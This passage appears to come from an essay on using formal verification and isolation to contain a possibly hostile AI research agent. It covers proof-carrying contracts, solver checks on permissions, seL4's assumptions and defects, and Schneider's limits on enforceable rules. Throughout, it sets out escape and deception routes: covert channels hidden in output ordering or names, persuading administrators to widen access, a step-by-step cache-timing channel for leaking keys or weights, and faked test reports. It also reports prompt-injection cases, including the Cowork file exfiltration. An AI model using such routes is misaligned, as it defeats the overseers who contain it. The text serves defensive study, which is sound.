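Some of that freedom can do harm. Suppose the function sorts customer records by date and the company publishes the names in that order. The specification allows records with the same date to appear in any order, so a function that put richer customers first within each date would satisfy it and reveal who is richer. Twenty records with the same date have 20! possible orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which is enough to encode 61 bits. The order of 58 such records could encode a 256-bit key.

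The laboratory can close this channel by adding a third requirement, that items with equal dates stay in their original order. Each input then has exactly one correct output. But the specification still permits a function that takes a second on most lists and a week on one particular list, unless the laboratory also limits the running time. A can also choose the names and comments in the code. If *N* versions of the patch are acceptable, A's choice among them can carry log₂(*N*) bits to anyone who reads the code, possibly including a later copy of A.

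Suppose A's report adds that the new function is twice as fast and needs no security review. The proof has no bearing on either claim, but a reviewer who has just seen a checker accept the proof may trust A's other statements more than they should. If the laboratory only wanted sorting functions from an agent it distrusts, it could sensibly discard the report and accept only the patch and proof. But it also wants A to recommend experiments and explain surprising results, and nobody has a specification for a good recommendation.

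### A proof for every tool call

An agent that acts directly, for example by spending money, needs a different arrangement because its actions cannot always be undone. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) put the agent in a sandbox called the Airlock, where it can affect the outside world only by calling a fixed set of tools. Before each call runs, the agent must supply a proof that the call will not break the clauses of a contract. The Airlock generates the statement to be proved, so the agent cannot substitute an easier one.

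In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI to arrange a trip. The contract has three clauses that must hold at every moment. Commitments may not exceed 2,000 euros, the family's passport may go only to an approved consulate, and every hotel must have a rating of at least 7. Suppose the agent has already committed 900 euros and wants to book a room whose price, with fees, is capped at *m*. The budget part of its proof must establish that

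900 + *c* ≤ 2,000 for every possible charge *c* ≤ *m*

This is true if *m* is 1,100 and false if *m* is 1,101. The contract needs no limit on individual payments, so the agent can divide the budget in any way. Moon and Varshney's framework, by contrast, enforces fixed rules on typed actions with a proof that people check once in advance.

The other clauses work similarly. When a malicious email contains instructions to send the passport to a different address, the agent cannot prove that the address is approved, so the Airlock blocks the call even though it has not detected the attack.

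Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold throughout the contract for every agent, including a malicious one. The theorem depends on isolation, because an agent that could read the passport could type its number into a hotel's comment box despite the passport clause. The Airlock keeps the passport's contents from the agent, which can only ask a tool to send the passport. The parties must also trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the formal descriptions of the tools. If the booking tool's description puts every fee under the cap but a hotel adds a charge later, the agent could exceed the budget even though its proof is correct.

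The contract may also be wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues write that enforcement "cannot repair an agreement that says the wrong thing". The Airlock also makes the agent less useful, because it refuses a safe action if the agent cannot find a proof that the action is safe.

A contract of this kind could remove one of the research agent's opportunities to lie. Recall the separate partition T, which runs the tests on A's patches. The laboratory could give A a form with a field for the test result and add this clause:

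If A's form lists patch *p* as "passed", then T's record for *p* is "passed".

The program that reports success without running any tests could not submit a false result on this form. The laboratory could treat the safety report similarly by having a trusted program count the trials in which the new model helped with dangerous requests. In both cases, the laboratory relies on a record that A does not control instead of A's own report. The check applies only to the form, so A could still mislead R in a free-text comment, and it does not show that the tests are good.

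Some clauses need a judgment that a formula can't make, such as whether a hotel suits a family. For these, the parties appoint an "expert", which may be a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as true. The Airlock records the verdict, so the agent cannot keep asking about the same evidence until it gets a better answer. A laboratory could make "this patch is safe to merge" such a clause. A's proof would then show that the expert had approved the patch, but the expert could be wrong. A also writes the code that the expert reads, and could write it to mislead the expert.

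### Checking the permissions themselves

A laboratory can also guard against advice like the research agent's, which persuaded an administrator to connect the agent to the network. It can set an outer limit on A's permissions and check every proposed policy against that limit before the policy takes effect.

A policy can have too many rules and exceptions for a person to check every combination reliably, but an automatic solver can do so. Let P(*r*) mean that the proposed policy allows a request *r*, and let B(*r*) mean that the outer limit allows it. The solver looks for a request that satisfies

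P(*r*) and not B(*r*)

If no such request exists, the policy stays within the limit. If one exists, the solver produces it as an example. The solver treats the rules as formulas, so it does not have to try every possible request.

Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces its solver-based tool with an example. A company allows network connections on ports 80 and 443, but only in its production system. Its rule is "production and port 80, or production and port 443". Suppose an AI agent simplifies this to "production and port 80, or port 443". The two rules look alike and agree on every connection within production, so a test that covered only production would not reveal the mistake. A solver would find that the new rule also allows port 443 outside production.

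Nvidia applies the method to AI agents in OpenShell, its software for running them in sandboxes. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) introduces it as a way to reason about permission changes during long tasks. According to Nvidia's *OpenShell*, the prover checks whether "modeled permissions" stay within the operator's limits and can identify a specific action that would exceed them. The check includes access that comes from outside services, which matters because a harmless-looking policy can let an agent use a credential with wider rights than the policy's author realized.

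Nvidia also tested whether agents could persuade an AI reviewer to grant them more access. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that challenger agents spent twelve sessions trying to obtain write access to a protected code repository. The reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal that would have granted write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and the agents never wrote to the repository.

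Here a formal check caught a reviewer's error, as the middle view predicts. But this was one error in a company's test of its own product. The proposal was also malformed, so a much simpler check might have rejected it.

The guarantee covers only the modeled permissions. Suppose A asks for permission to download software libraries, and the model classes a download as receiving data. The solver may then correctly confirm that, within the model, A still cannot send anything to N. But the model omits a channel, because a download request contains the name of the library, and A can choose names that spell out a message to whoever runs the server.

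A solver also checks policies only against the limit people give it. If A's report persuades the administrator to raise the limit itself, the solver will approve the new policy. The laboratory should make the limit much harder to change than the everyday policy, for example by requiring several people who do not read A's reports to agree.

### How developers combine the layers

Companies that deploy agents already combine isolation with other defenses, though mostly without proofs. Anthropic groups its defenses by whether they protect the environment where the agent runs, the model, or the outside content the agent reads. It relies on the environment for hard limits. For example, if a password never enters the sandbox, the agent cannot leak it, whatever its reasons for trying. Training, instructions and classifiers (smaller models that look for signs of trouble) only make bad behavior less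 likely.

Anthropic's figures show how much these other defenses leave for isolation to handle. In a test using malicious instructions hidden in content, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1 percent of single attempts, but in 5 to 6 percent of cases when they could adapt and try 100 times. Claude Code's auto mode stops about 83 percent of the actions in which an agent oversteps its task and misses the other 17 percent. Adding a second reviewer of the same quality would reduce the misses to about 3 percent if the two reviewers' errors were independent, but would add nothing if the same misleading text fooled both. A network block is useful alongside either reviewer because no text can change what it blocks.

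In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's defenses did little because the instruction came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would work in such a case.

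Isolation can also make human review more effective by reducing how much people have to review. Claude Code's users approved about 93 percent of permission requests, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention as the requests accumulated. When Anthropic put the agent in a sandbox where it could do ordinary work without asking, requests fell by 84 percent.

Nvidia divides the work similarly. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes an application layer with the model and its tools, a runtime layer that isolates the agent and enforces its permissions, and an infrastructure layer beneath them. A monitor called Sentry runs in the infrastructure layer on a separate processor, in the path between the agent and its model, and can stop an agent that tries to leave its sandbox. Because Sentry runs on separate hardware, an agent that took over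 the main machine would not automatically control it.

### When the check on the channel fails

The middle view depends heavily on the programs that check each channel, and Anthropic found these were the weakest part of its systems. The widely used isolation software beneath its products held up well, but the company's most consequential failure involved a network proxy it had written itself for Claude Cowork, an agent that works on files on a user's computer.

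The proxy allowed traffic only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own, which the product needs to function. Outside researchers put a file in the user's folder with hidden instructions and a key to an Anthropic account they controlled. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy let the files through because they were going to an approved address, so the data was exfiltrated even though, in Anthropic's words, the sandbox "worked perfectly."

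Proving that the proxy sent traffic only to approved addresses would not have prevented this, because the proxy did exactly that. Labels on the files might not have helped either. One of the example policies in *Tether* exempts a list of approved hosts from its rule against uploading sensitive data, and a laboratory that put Anthropic's address on that list would have let data out by the same route. Anthropic changed the rule so that the proxy accepts only requests with the session's own credentials. A proof of the new rule would be useful, but people learned that they needed the rule by seeing the old one fail.

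Layers can also interfere with each other. Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, and companies that use it complained that their security software could not monitor activity inside. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring. Similarly, a laboratory that isolates A but wants to watch what it does inside the partition has to let some record of A's activity out. That record is another permitted channel, and A's actions determine much of what goes into it.

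## Does the theorem cover the machine the AI runs on?

Labels, contracts and narrow channels all depend on a kernel that keeps the research agent A in its partition. The isolation theorem covers the kernel only on the machine that the proof describes. A real computer also has caches, startup code and devices, which the proof either leaves out or assumes to work. An agent trying to escape could attack any of them.

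### What the seL4 proofs assume

A kernel isolation theorem proves that the partitions are isolated if certain assumptions hold. Trustworthy Systems lists most of the assumptions behind the seL4 proofs, and the seL4 Foundation adds the assumption of correct configuration. The right-hand column shows what a hostile agent might gain if a given assumption were false.

| Assumption | Possible gain for the agent |
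|---|---|
| About 600 lines of assembly code, which mostly run when a program enters or leaves the kernel, are correct | Values that another partition left in a register |
| The hardware works as specified, and nobody has tampered with it | Whatever the fault allows, possibly access to all memory |
| The kernel manages the caches and the processor's stored address translations correctly | Continued access to memory that the kernel has taken back |
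| About 1,200 lines of startup code leave the kernel in the right initial state | Permissions that nobody meant A to have |
| Devices that access memory directly are absent or well behaved | A way to read or change the vault's memory through a device |
| The system builder has given out capabilities as the flow policy requires | A connection that the policy forbids |
| The model of the hardware includes every route by which information can travel (confidentiality only) | Secrets inferred from how long operations take |

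The line counts come from an early version of the kernel. Trustworthy Systems acknowledges that the last assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing. The confidentiality theorem is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model.

The proof also leaves room for human error in how it handles address translation. The kernel controls the hardware that translates programs' memory addresses, and the same hardware affects how the kernel reads its own data. The developers proved the conditions they thought necessary for this to work, but the proof checker can't detect any they missed. An error in the checking itself is much less likely, and Trustworthy Systems advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about its assumptions instead.

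The assumption about devices is a particular problem for AI. A device with direct memory access can read and write memory without the checks that the processor applies to programs. The accelerators that run large AI models work this way, so the proof must also assume that the accelerator, its internal software and its driver behave correctly. Some computers have a unit that restricts which memory each device can reach, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified configuration takes that unit into account.

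### Which kernels have which proofs

Andronick warns that someone who downloads seL4 may not get a verified kernel, because the developers have verified only some configurations. On 64-bit Arm processors, seL4 now has proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality. The MCS configuration, which supports real-time systems that mix critical and less critical tasks, has a functional correctness proof on 64-bit RISC-V. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), the corresponding proof for 64-bit Arm is still in progress. A laboratory that wants isolation would need more than functional correctness.

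The seL4 Foundation lists two important configurations as unverified: kernels that run on several processor cores at once, and kernels that use VT-x, Intel's hardware support for virtual machines. A laboratory would probably want to run its agent in a Linux virtual machine on an ordinary server with many Intel cores, which the theorem does not yet cover.

Before seL4 version 16.0.0, a builder who accepted the default settings on some Arm processors got a kernel that differed from the verified one. The seL4 Foundation changed two defaults in that release to match the verified builds. Some configurations also have a proof that the compiled machine code matches the C code, but a laboratory using any other configuration has to trust the compiler, which can make mistakes. For example, version 16.0.0 includes a fix for a system call that the GCC 14.2 compiler translated wrongly on RISC-V.

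Confidentiality holds only between the domains of seL4's domain scheduler, not between arbitrary threads. It also depends on the schedule that gives each domain its turn on the processor. Builders used to write this schedule in a file that became part of the kernel. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 15.0.0 Release*, they now set it with initialization code outside the kernel, so they have to get this code right too.

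### Timing channels

A processor keeps copies of recently used data in a cache, a small memory that it can read much faster than main memory. When two partitions take turns on a processor, each can leave traces in the cache that the other can detect. Suppose A wants to send one bit to the network partition N, which the policy forbids:

1. N reads a block of its own memory, which puts a copy in the cache.
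2. A runs next. To send a 1, it reads enough of its own memory to push N's copy out of the cache. To send a 0, it does nothing.
3. N reads its block again and measures the time. A slow read means 1, and a fast read means 0.

Each partition read only its own memory, so the kernel enforced every access rule. N would need to run software that listens for the signal, and an outside accomplice might install that software.

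If the partitions switched 1,000 times a second and A sent one bit at each switch, sending a 256-bit key would take about a quarter of a second and sending a terabyte of weights about 250 years. If N could distinguish 100 separate parts of the cache, A could send 100 bits at each switch, and the terabyte would take about two and a half years. A program that counts what A sends to the reviewer R would not count any of these bits. The channel also breaks effect exclusivity, because A affects the outside world without using the verified interface.

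Information can leak without the sender's cooperation. Suppose the vault V encrypts data with a program that reads different parts of its memory depending on the key. If A shares a cache with V, it can time its own reads to work out which parts V used, and so learn something about the key. Taking precise clocks away from A would make this harder, but it would not stop A from signaling to N, because only the receiver needs a clock.

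### Time protection and its proof

An operating system can close channels like this one with time protection, which Qian Ge, Gernot Heiser and colleagues proposed in 2019. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes how it works. The kernel gives each partition its own share of the larger cache outside the processor core. It can't divide the small cache and other hidden state inside the core, so it resets them to fixed contents whenever it switches partitions. The reset can take longer if the previous partition changed more data, so the kernel also waits until a fixed time has passed.

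Ge and colleagues built this into seL4 and measured its effect on Arm and x86 processors. Measurement can show that known attacks no longer work, but it can't rule out attacks nobody has tried.

The research agent's policy creates another difficulty because it lets the code store C influence A but doesn't let A influence C. The obvious way to implement this, a page of memory that C writes and A can only read, leaks information from A to C. Sison shows that this happens even when the kernel has divided the cache, because both partitions use the part that holds the page. When A reads the page, it can push out data that C left in that part of the cache. C's next access to that data is then slow, so C can tell that A has been reading.

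Each workaround on existing processors had a drawback. Copying the data between separate pages is slow, and reserving part of the cache for shared pages wastes space. Replacing the old cache contents by reading other data still leaks information, and nobody could verify this method without a model of how the cache chooses what to replace. Sison's group now uses a RISC-V platform called Cheshire, whose cache hardware lets the kernel flush one part at a time.

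In July 2026, the group was still working on the proof that seL4's abstract specification provides time protection. The C code and the one-way pages need proofs too. Until all of these are complete, a lab can have a confidentiality theorem that doesn't cover timing, or a defense against timing attacks that has been tested but not proved.

The proof will also depend on the chip. Sison writes that it relies "entirely on a new hardware–software contract". A processor's manual usually describes what each instruction computes, but not every trace it leaves in a cache. A contract for time protection has to specify what hidden state exists and how the kernel can divide or reset it. The theorem will apply only to processors that satisfy the contract, and a manufacturer could break it by adding a feature to make the processor faster.

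### Programs above the kernel

Programs that check A's messages run above the kernel in their own partitions, and they need proofs too. To verify such a program, developers have to know what each system call does. They write this as {P} *f* {Q}, which means that if P is true before the program calls *f*, then Q is true afterwards. For a checker between A and R, *f* might be the call that waits for a message, and Q might be that the checker's buffer now contains exactly the message A sent.

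The seL4 proofs do not yet provide statements like this. Sison claims that seL4 "has not been proved functionally correct enough to verify its users", meaning the programs that run on it. The kernel's specification describes how the whole machine's state changes, while a program's developer needs to know the state of that one program when a call returns. The reference manual describes this, but its description is "not quite yet what's been proved".

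Sison's example is the library of Microkit, a framework for building systems on seL4. The library waits for messages in a loop, and people who verify it have to assume that the call it uses to wait works as they expect.

This affects the strongest design for containment, which puts Moon and Varshney's verified framework on a verified kernel. Each part can have a valid proof, but nobody has proved that the kernel's calls behave as the framework needs. A bug fixed in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) shows the risk. It affected a call in the MCS configuration, which had no completed proof at the time. The kernel sometimes returned a message with content but gave its length as zero, so a checker that trusted the length could have treated the message as empty.

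### What the release notes show

If the proofs are sound, new defects should turn up only outside the proved code. The security fixes in recent releases allow a check of this:

| Release | Defect | Where it was | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.0.0, November 2025 | Faulty records of virtual processors could crash an x86 machine | Unverified configuration | Mathieu Mirmont of Neutrality, a cloud hosting company |
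| 16.0.0, July 2026 | A cache operation could crash a 32-bit Arm machine | Unproved part of verified configurations | Not named |
| 16.0.0, July 2026 | Software in a virtual machine could help take over an x86 machine | Unverified configuration | Not named |
| 16.0.0, July 2026 | One virtual machine could overwrite another's register on Arm | Unproved part of verified configurations | Not named |
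| 17.0.0, later in 2026 | Several, which the announcement does not itemize | Unverified configurations and unproved code in verified ones | Anthropic, for some of them |

None of the four itemized defects was in proved code. The release notes do not credit an AI system with finding any of them.

The crash on 32-bit Arm came from cache maintenance, which the proofs assume is correct. A program could request maintenance on a memory page that was no longer in use. The kernel didn't check for this, and the resulting fault stopped the whole machine. To trigger it, a program needed permission to map and unmap memory, which the two standard frameworks for building on seL4 do not give to their components. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* had already fixed a similar crash in the cache code for 64-bit Arm, so there was reason to suspect this part of the kernel.

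The register defect matters more for isolation. When the kernel switches between programs, it must save one program's registers and load the other's. The kernel failed to do this properly for a register that operating systems use to look up memory addresses. With careful timing, an operating system in one virtual machine could change the value that another was about to read.

This small integrity violation affected verified Arm configurations. The theorem remains valid because it assumes the switching code is correct. An agent with full control of its own Linux virtual machine could run code with the privileges this attack requires. Two cooperating virtual machines could presumably also have used the register to pass data.

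The takeover on x86 was the most dangerous of the four. Software inside a virtual machine, working with the program that manages that machine, could make the kernel run code of the attacker's choice, which would give the attacker control of everything on the computer, including V. The software could not do this alone, so an agent in the virtual machine would have had to take over the managing program first. The defect was present in three successive releases.

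In its announcement of version 17.0.0, the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting "a number of these issues" but doesn't say whether an AI model found them. It is plausible that one did, since Anthropic uses its models to search for bugs in other software. The Foundation writes that the audit strengthened the parts of the kernel that the proofs make no guarantees about.

### Two readings of the same record

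Supporters of verification can say that the proofs held wherever they applied. According to the seL4 Foundation, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, or an integrity defect since the integrity proof was finished. Heiser cites a rule of thumb of 1 to 3 bugs per 1,000 lines of ordinary code. The verified kernel has about 10,000 lines, so by that rule it would have had 10 to 30 bugs without verification.

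Much of seL4's advantage over Linux in the number of security flaws could come from its small size. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that OpenAI's agents found 948 distinct flaws that let an ordinary user gain greater privileges, some of them already known. Linux has more than 40 million lines of code, so this is about one flaw per 42,000 lines. At the same rate, a kernel of 10,000 lines would have about 0.25 such flaws on average, even without a proof.

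Skeptics can reply that an agent attacks the whole machine, including the parts without proofs. The Foundation itself reports that even verified configurations have had small defects in every category the proofs don't cover, including hardware assumptions, compiler assumptions and startup code. A crash stops a laboratory's work whether or not the proof covered the faulty code. "No defects since 2009" makes the machine sound safer than it is if it counts only defects in the proved code.

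Both readings fit the record, but the defects' consequences are a reason to use a verified configuration. The two itemized defects that affected verified configurations could crash the machine or change one register. Neither alone would have let A read the vault's memory or open a connection to N. The defect that gave an attacker full control was in a configuration with no proof. Four defects are too few to establish a pattern, though, and people find defects only in the code they examine.

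### What to ask when a product is "verified"

The release record is easy to interpret because seL4's developers publish their assumptions. Buyers of other products may have less information. In *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) examine what a formal proof about software is worth to its users. Toby Murray also led the work on seL4's 2013 confidentiality theorem. The fine print is the proof's list of assumptions. The side effects are the changes developers make to the software to make a proof possible, and the restrictions users must follow for the proof to keep applying.

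The requirement to use seL4's domain scheduler is a side effect of this kind. A laboratory that wants confidentiality has to give each domain a fixed period on the processor, so some processor time may be wasted when a domain has nothing to do. The laboratory might loosen the schedule to get more work from its hardware. The software would appear to run just as well, but the laboratory would lose the verified guarantee of confidentiality.

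People can use the word "verified" loosely. A tool called Hazmat carried that label in August 2026, although the check covered only a model of its design. Such a check can find a sequence of steps that would defeat even a perfect implementation, but it can't show that the code matches the model, and neither can InferNode's count of states.

Suppose a design blocks the network before it starts an agent. A checker can confirm that, in a model of this design, the agent never runs with an open network. If the actual code starts the agent first and blocks the network a tenth of a second later, the result about the model is still true, but the agent has had time to send a password.

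A buyer should therefore ask whether the proof covers the design, the source code or the compiled program. The buyer should also ask what property it proves, since a program proven never to crash can still leak information. Other necessary details are the exact version and settings the proof covers and the parts of the product it leaves out. Most of these answers are in the public documents for seL4 on 64-bit Arm. For Hazmat, the answer to the first question rules out any claim about the running program.

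### Does a proof weaken as models improve?

Moon and Varshney are right that the theorem does not weaken as models improve, but a more capable agent is better at finding where the theorem's assumptions fail.

Suppose a machine depends on eight assumptions, and each has a 5 percent chance of hiding a flaw that would let A escape. Let *f* be the chance that A finds a given flaw. If the flaws and A's searches are independent, the chance that A escapes is:

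1 − (1 − 0.05 × *f*)⁸

The risk is about 4 percent for an agent that finds a tenth of such flaws and about 31 percent for one that finds nine tenths. These numbers are invented, but they show how the risk can rise while the kernel, its proof and the hardware stay the same.

Models are getting better at this kind of search. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which models received unpatched source code containing 21 known logic bugs, which are violations of rules a program is supposed to follow. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

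Some of the improvement could come from memorization, because the newer models recognized many of the older bugs without seeing any code. Of the nine bugs that no model recognized, the same three models found none, one and five. The test programs were a database and some compression and image software, so the results are only indirect evidence about kernels.

In code reviews, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of 21 bugs when it had to work out the rules from the code, and 20 when researchers also told it which rule each bug violated. A published list of a proof's assumptions gives an attacker similar help, because it identifies the rules that the proof doesn't guarantee. The list helps defenders in the same way, and it is much shorter for seL4 than it would be for Linux.

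Help Net Security also reports new flaws in layers that a kernel proof assumes are correct. One was in Caliptra, a component that checks a chip's internal software before the chip runs it, and could have let the chip run software that had not passed the check. Another was in the compiler for the Rust programming language. These flaws did not affect any theorem about seL4, but similar flaws in a laboratory's own hardware or tools could mean that such a theorem does not apply to its machine.

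Defenders can use the same models and start before the agent does. If they find a flaw and the laboratory installs the fix before the agent can exploit it, the 5 percent in the formula falls. Because of the proof, they can concentrate on the hardware, the configuration and a few thousand lines of unproved code. Better models may therefore make verified kernels more attractive than unverified ones, even as the risk from each remaining flaw grows.

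Installing a fix can mean giving up the proof for a while. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Releases*, the developers fix bugs only in the latest version and guarantee working proofs only for released versions. Versions 16.0.0 and 17.0.0 both require changes to programs that use the kernel directly. A laboratory that learns of a serious flaw between releases can keep running a verified kernel it knows is vulnerable, apply a fix that may not yet have a matching proof, or switch the agent off until the next release.

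## Can harm be written as a rule at the boundary?

A program that checks the research agent's messages needs a rule to apply, even on a machine that satisfies every assumption of the isolation theorem. Whether a laboratory can write that rule depends on what information the program would need to detect the harm.

### Three kinds of harm

When a harm consists of a single action, the checker can detect it from one request. For example, if A may send files only to three listed addresses and asks to send a file to a fourth, the checker needs only the request and the list to detect the violation.

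A sequence harm is visible only across several requests. Suppose the laboratory lets A buy computing time, with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. A can then spend $18,000 by making twenty transfers of $900, since each is under the limit. To prevent this, the checker must keep a running total, T, starting at zero. When A requests a transfer of *c* dollars, the checker allows it and adds *c* to T if T + *c* ≤ 1,000, and otherwise refuses. The checker now refuses the second $900 transfer, because it would bring the total to $1,800.

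The laboratory also has to choose the right total. If T resets every midnight, A can still spend $18,000 in twenty days. If each copy of A has its own total, twenty copies can spend that much in a minute.

An outside-fact harm depends on something that neither the request nor the record contains. Suppose A reports that a new training method raised a model's test score by three points. If the test questions were also in the training data, the experiment was unsound and the laboratory may waste months on the method, but the report has the same wording as it would if the experiment were sound.

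A laboratory can give the checker some outside facts by recording more. For example, a trusted program could log every file that A's experiment opens, and the checker could reject results from any run that trained on the test questions. It is much harder to record whether the test measures anything worth knowing.

### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce. His monitor watches one run of a program and stops the program if its next step would break the rule. Firewalls and operating system access checks work this way. The monitor can't see what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances.

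Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

- **One run at a time.** Whether a run is acceptable depends on that run alone.
- **No later rescue.** If the beginning of a run breaks the rule, every continuation breaks it too.
- **A definite point.** If a run breaks the rule, it does so after some finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, even when the rules have nothing to do with danger. To enforce a rule against sending messages after reading a file, for example, the monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". It moves to the second state when the program reads a file, and from then on it stops the program if the program tries to send a message.

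A monitor can therefore prevent some harms that arise from a sequence of actions. Basin et al. (2012) give history-based access control, where past actions determine what is allowed next, as an example of an enforceable rule. The spending rule needs a record of only one number. Some rules would need a record that grows forever, but Schneider did not expect this to matter in practice.

| Rule for the research agent | What the monitor needs | Can it enforce the rule? |
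|---|---|---|
| Send only to listed addresses | the request and the list | yes |
| Spend at most $1,000 in total | a running total | yes |
| Report every security flaw eventually | the rest of the run | no |
| Report only sound experiments | a fact it does not receive | no |
| Noninterference | other possible runs | no |

The rule about security flaws has no definite point of violation, because A could always report the flaw later. If the monitor can tell when A has found a flaw, the laboratory could set a deadline of ten steps. The monitor could then stop A before an eleventh step if A had not reported the flaw, although stopping A would not produce the missing report. The monitor could not enforce a deadline of ten minutes this way, because the deadline would still pass after it stopped A.

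The rule about experiments fails for a different reason. A breaks it at a definite point, when it sends the report, but the monitor receives the same requests whether or not the experiment was sound. The monitor must make the same decision in both cases, so it will either let the unsound report through or block the sound one. A faster or cleverer monitor has the same problem unless it receives more information.

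Noninterference fails the first condition because, like other hyperproperties, it compares runs. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent information flow enforce a stronger rule, which implies that no information flows. For example, a kernel can refuse every attempt by A to write to memory that N can read, but this also blocks harmless writes, such as replacing a zero with another zero.

A proof in a theorem prover can cover all possible runs, which the monitor can't. In a verified kernel, the access checks act as the monitor, and the developers have proved in advance that a machine with those checks satisfies noninterference, so the kernel doesn't have to detect information leaks while it is running.

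Schneider also lists two requirements that isolation helps to meet. The program must not be able to alter the monitor, and the monitor must see every relevant step, much as effect exclusivity requires. He warns that some ways to send a message may be buried deep in the system.

### Dickson's objection

Researchers disagree about how much can be proved, mainly over harms that depend on outside facts. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that strong proofs about the physical and social world are not achievable in the near term. Among other proposals, he criticizes Tegmark and Omohundro's for machines that come with proofs of safety.

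Dickson's first example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a tool called PropCheck to check that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. They proved nothing about the landing or about a short circuit in the computer. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 percent to about 40 percent.

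He then considers a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless. Predicting its effects precisely would require simulating the human body, which has an estimated 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading research group simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Researchers would also need detailed measurements of a body to start the simulation. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain at the same detail would take up about a billion terabytes.

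Of his examples, the chatbot is closest to the research agent. To prove that an answer will not misinform anyone, a developer would need to know who will read it and what they will do with it. The reader might post it online, put it in a speech or send it to a stranger. Even the definition of misinformation is uncertain, because a true statement or real photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

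Dickson doubts that AI will remove these obstacles soon. He accepts that AI is getting better at finding proofs, but thinks that building the model and writing the specification are harder.

### Omohundro's reply

Omohundro replied in the comments that engineers can design systems whose safety can be proved, so they don't need to verify whatever system they already have. Another commenter objected that Dickson had criticized a more ambitious proposal than the actual one, which included narrower goals such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens.

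In a later discussion, Omohundro explained that a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the synthesizer would make only those. The machine would only look up each sequence in the list, so nobody would have to simulate a human body. This replaces a harm that depends on outside facts with a rule about single actions. The board still has to judge which sequences are safe, but it can take its time and use ordinary evidence, and a hostile AI can't change the list by sending requests to the machine.

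The drawback is that the machine will refuse a harmless new sequence until the board has approved it. This would rarely delay a hospital that orders the same few sequences every week, but it would often delay a laboratory developing new vaccines.

A research agent is much more like the vaccine laboratory. A list of approved reports would be useless because the laboratory wants reports that nobody has written yet. Lampson's masking rule fails here for the same reason.

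Dickson's critics in the comments are right that a designer can often avoid modeling the world by choosing a narrower rule, but this works only if the rule still allows the outputs people want. Another participant described a case where such a rule would be hard to find. A program's ordinary queries might trigger an unknown flaw in someone else's database server, so a proof about the program would have to account for software its developers have never seen.

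Omohundro also argued that physicists already know the fundamental laws behind everyday events. Other commenters disputed whether anyone could derive higher-level behavior from those laws in practice. Even if the laws are complete, nobody can currently use them to calculate whether a reviewer will approve a patch after reading a persuasive report.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said that he likes formal verification and favors a portfolio of approaches, but that many papers "substantially over-claim".

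### A world model with bounds

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes modeling outside facts. In its design, a world model predicts what would happen if people used an AI's output, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks the output against both. A rule can then concern outcomes as well as the output.

The verifier doesn't have to prove that harm is impossible. It can also establish an upper bound on its probability. Let *y* be an output and let P_W(harm | *y*) be the probability of harm that world model W predicts if the laboratory uses *y*. A gatekeeper would release *y* only if the verifier showed that

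P_W(harm | *y*) ≤ ε

where ε is a risk that society has agreed to accept. The bound has to be very small for an agent that produces a lot. If ε is one in a million and the laboratory uses 1,000 outputs a day, the total risk could be as high as one in a thousand per day, or about 36 percent over a year.

The bound also depends on the accuracy of the model W. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that W leaves out the way *y* would cause harm. Even if the verifier proved a bound of one in a million, the laboratory could not use it to claim a total risk below about 1 percent.

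Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | none, only assumptions implicit in the training data |
| 1 | a trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | machine-learned models of cause and effect, tested against models made by people |
| 3 | models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
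| 4 | models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | none, because the specification holds in every possible world |

A proof that a function sorts every list is a simple case of level 5, since the result does not depend on anything outside the computer. Engineers have built adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where they know or control much of the environment.

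Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impossible for AI systems that deal directly with human users or the world economy. For those systems, a machine would have to learn or write the model, and the main difficulty would be making it accurate. They also warn that many learning methods give wrong answers with high confidence in new situations, and that powerful AI is likely to create such situations.

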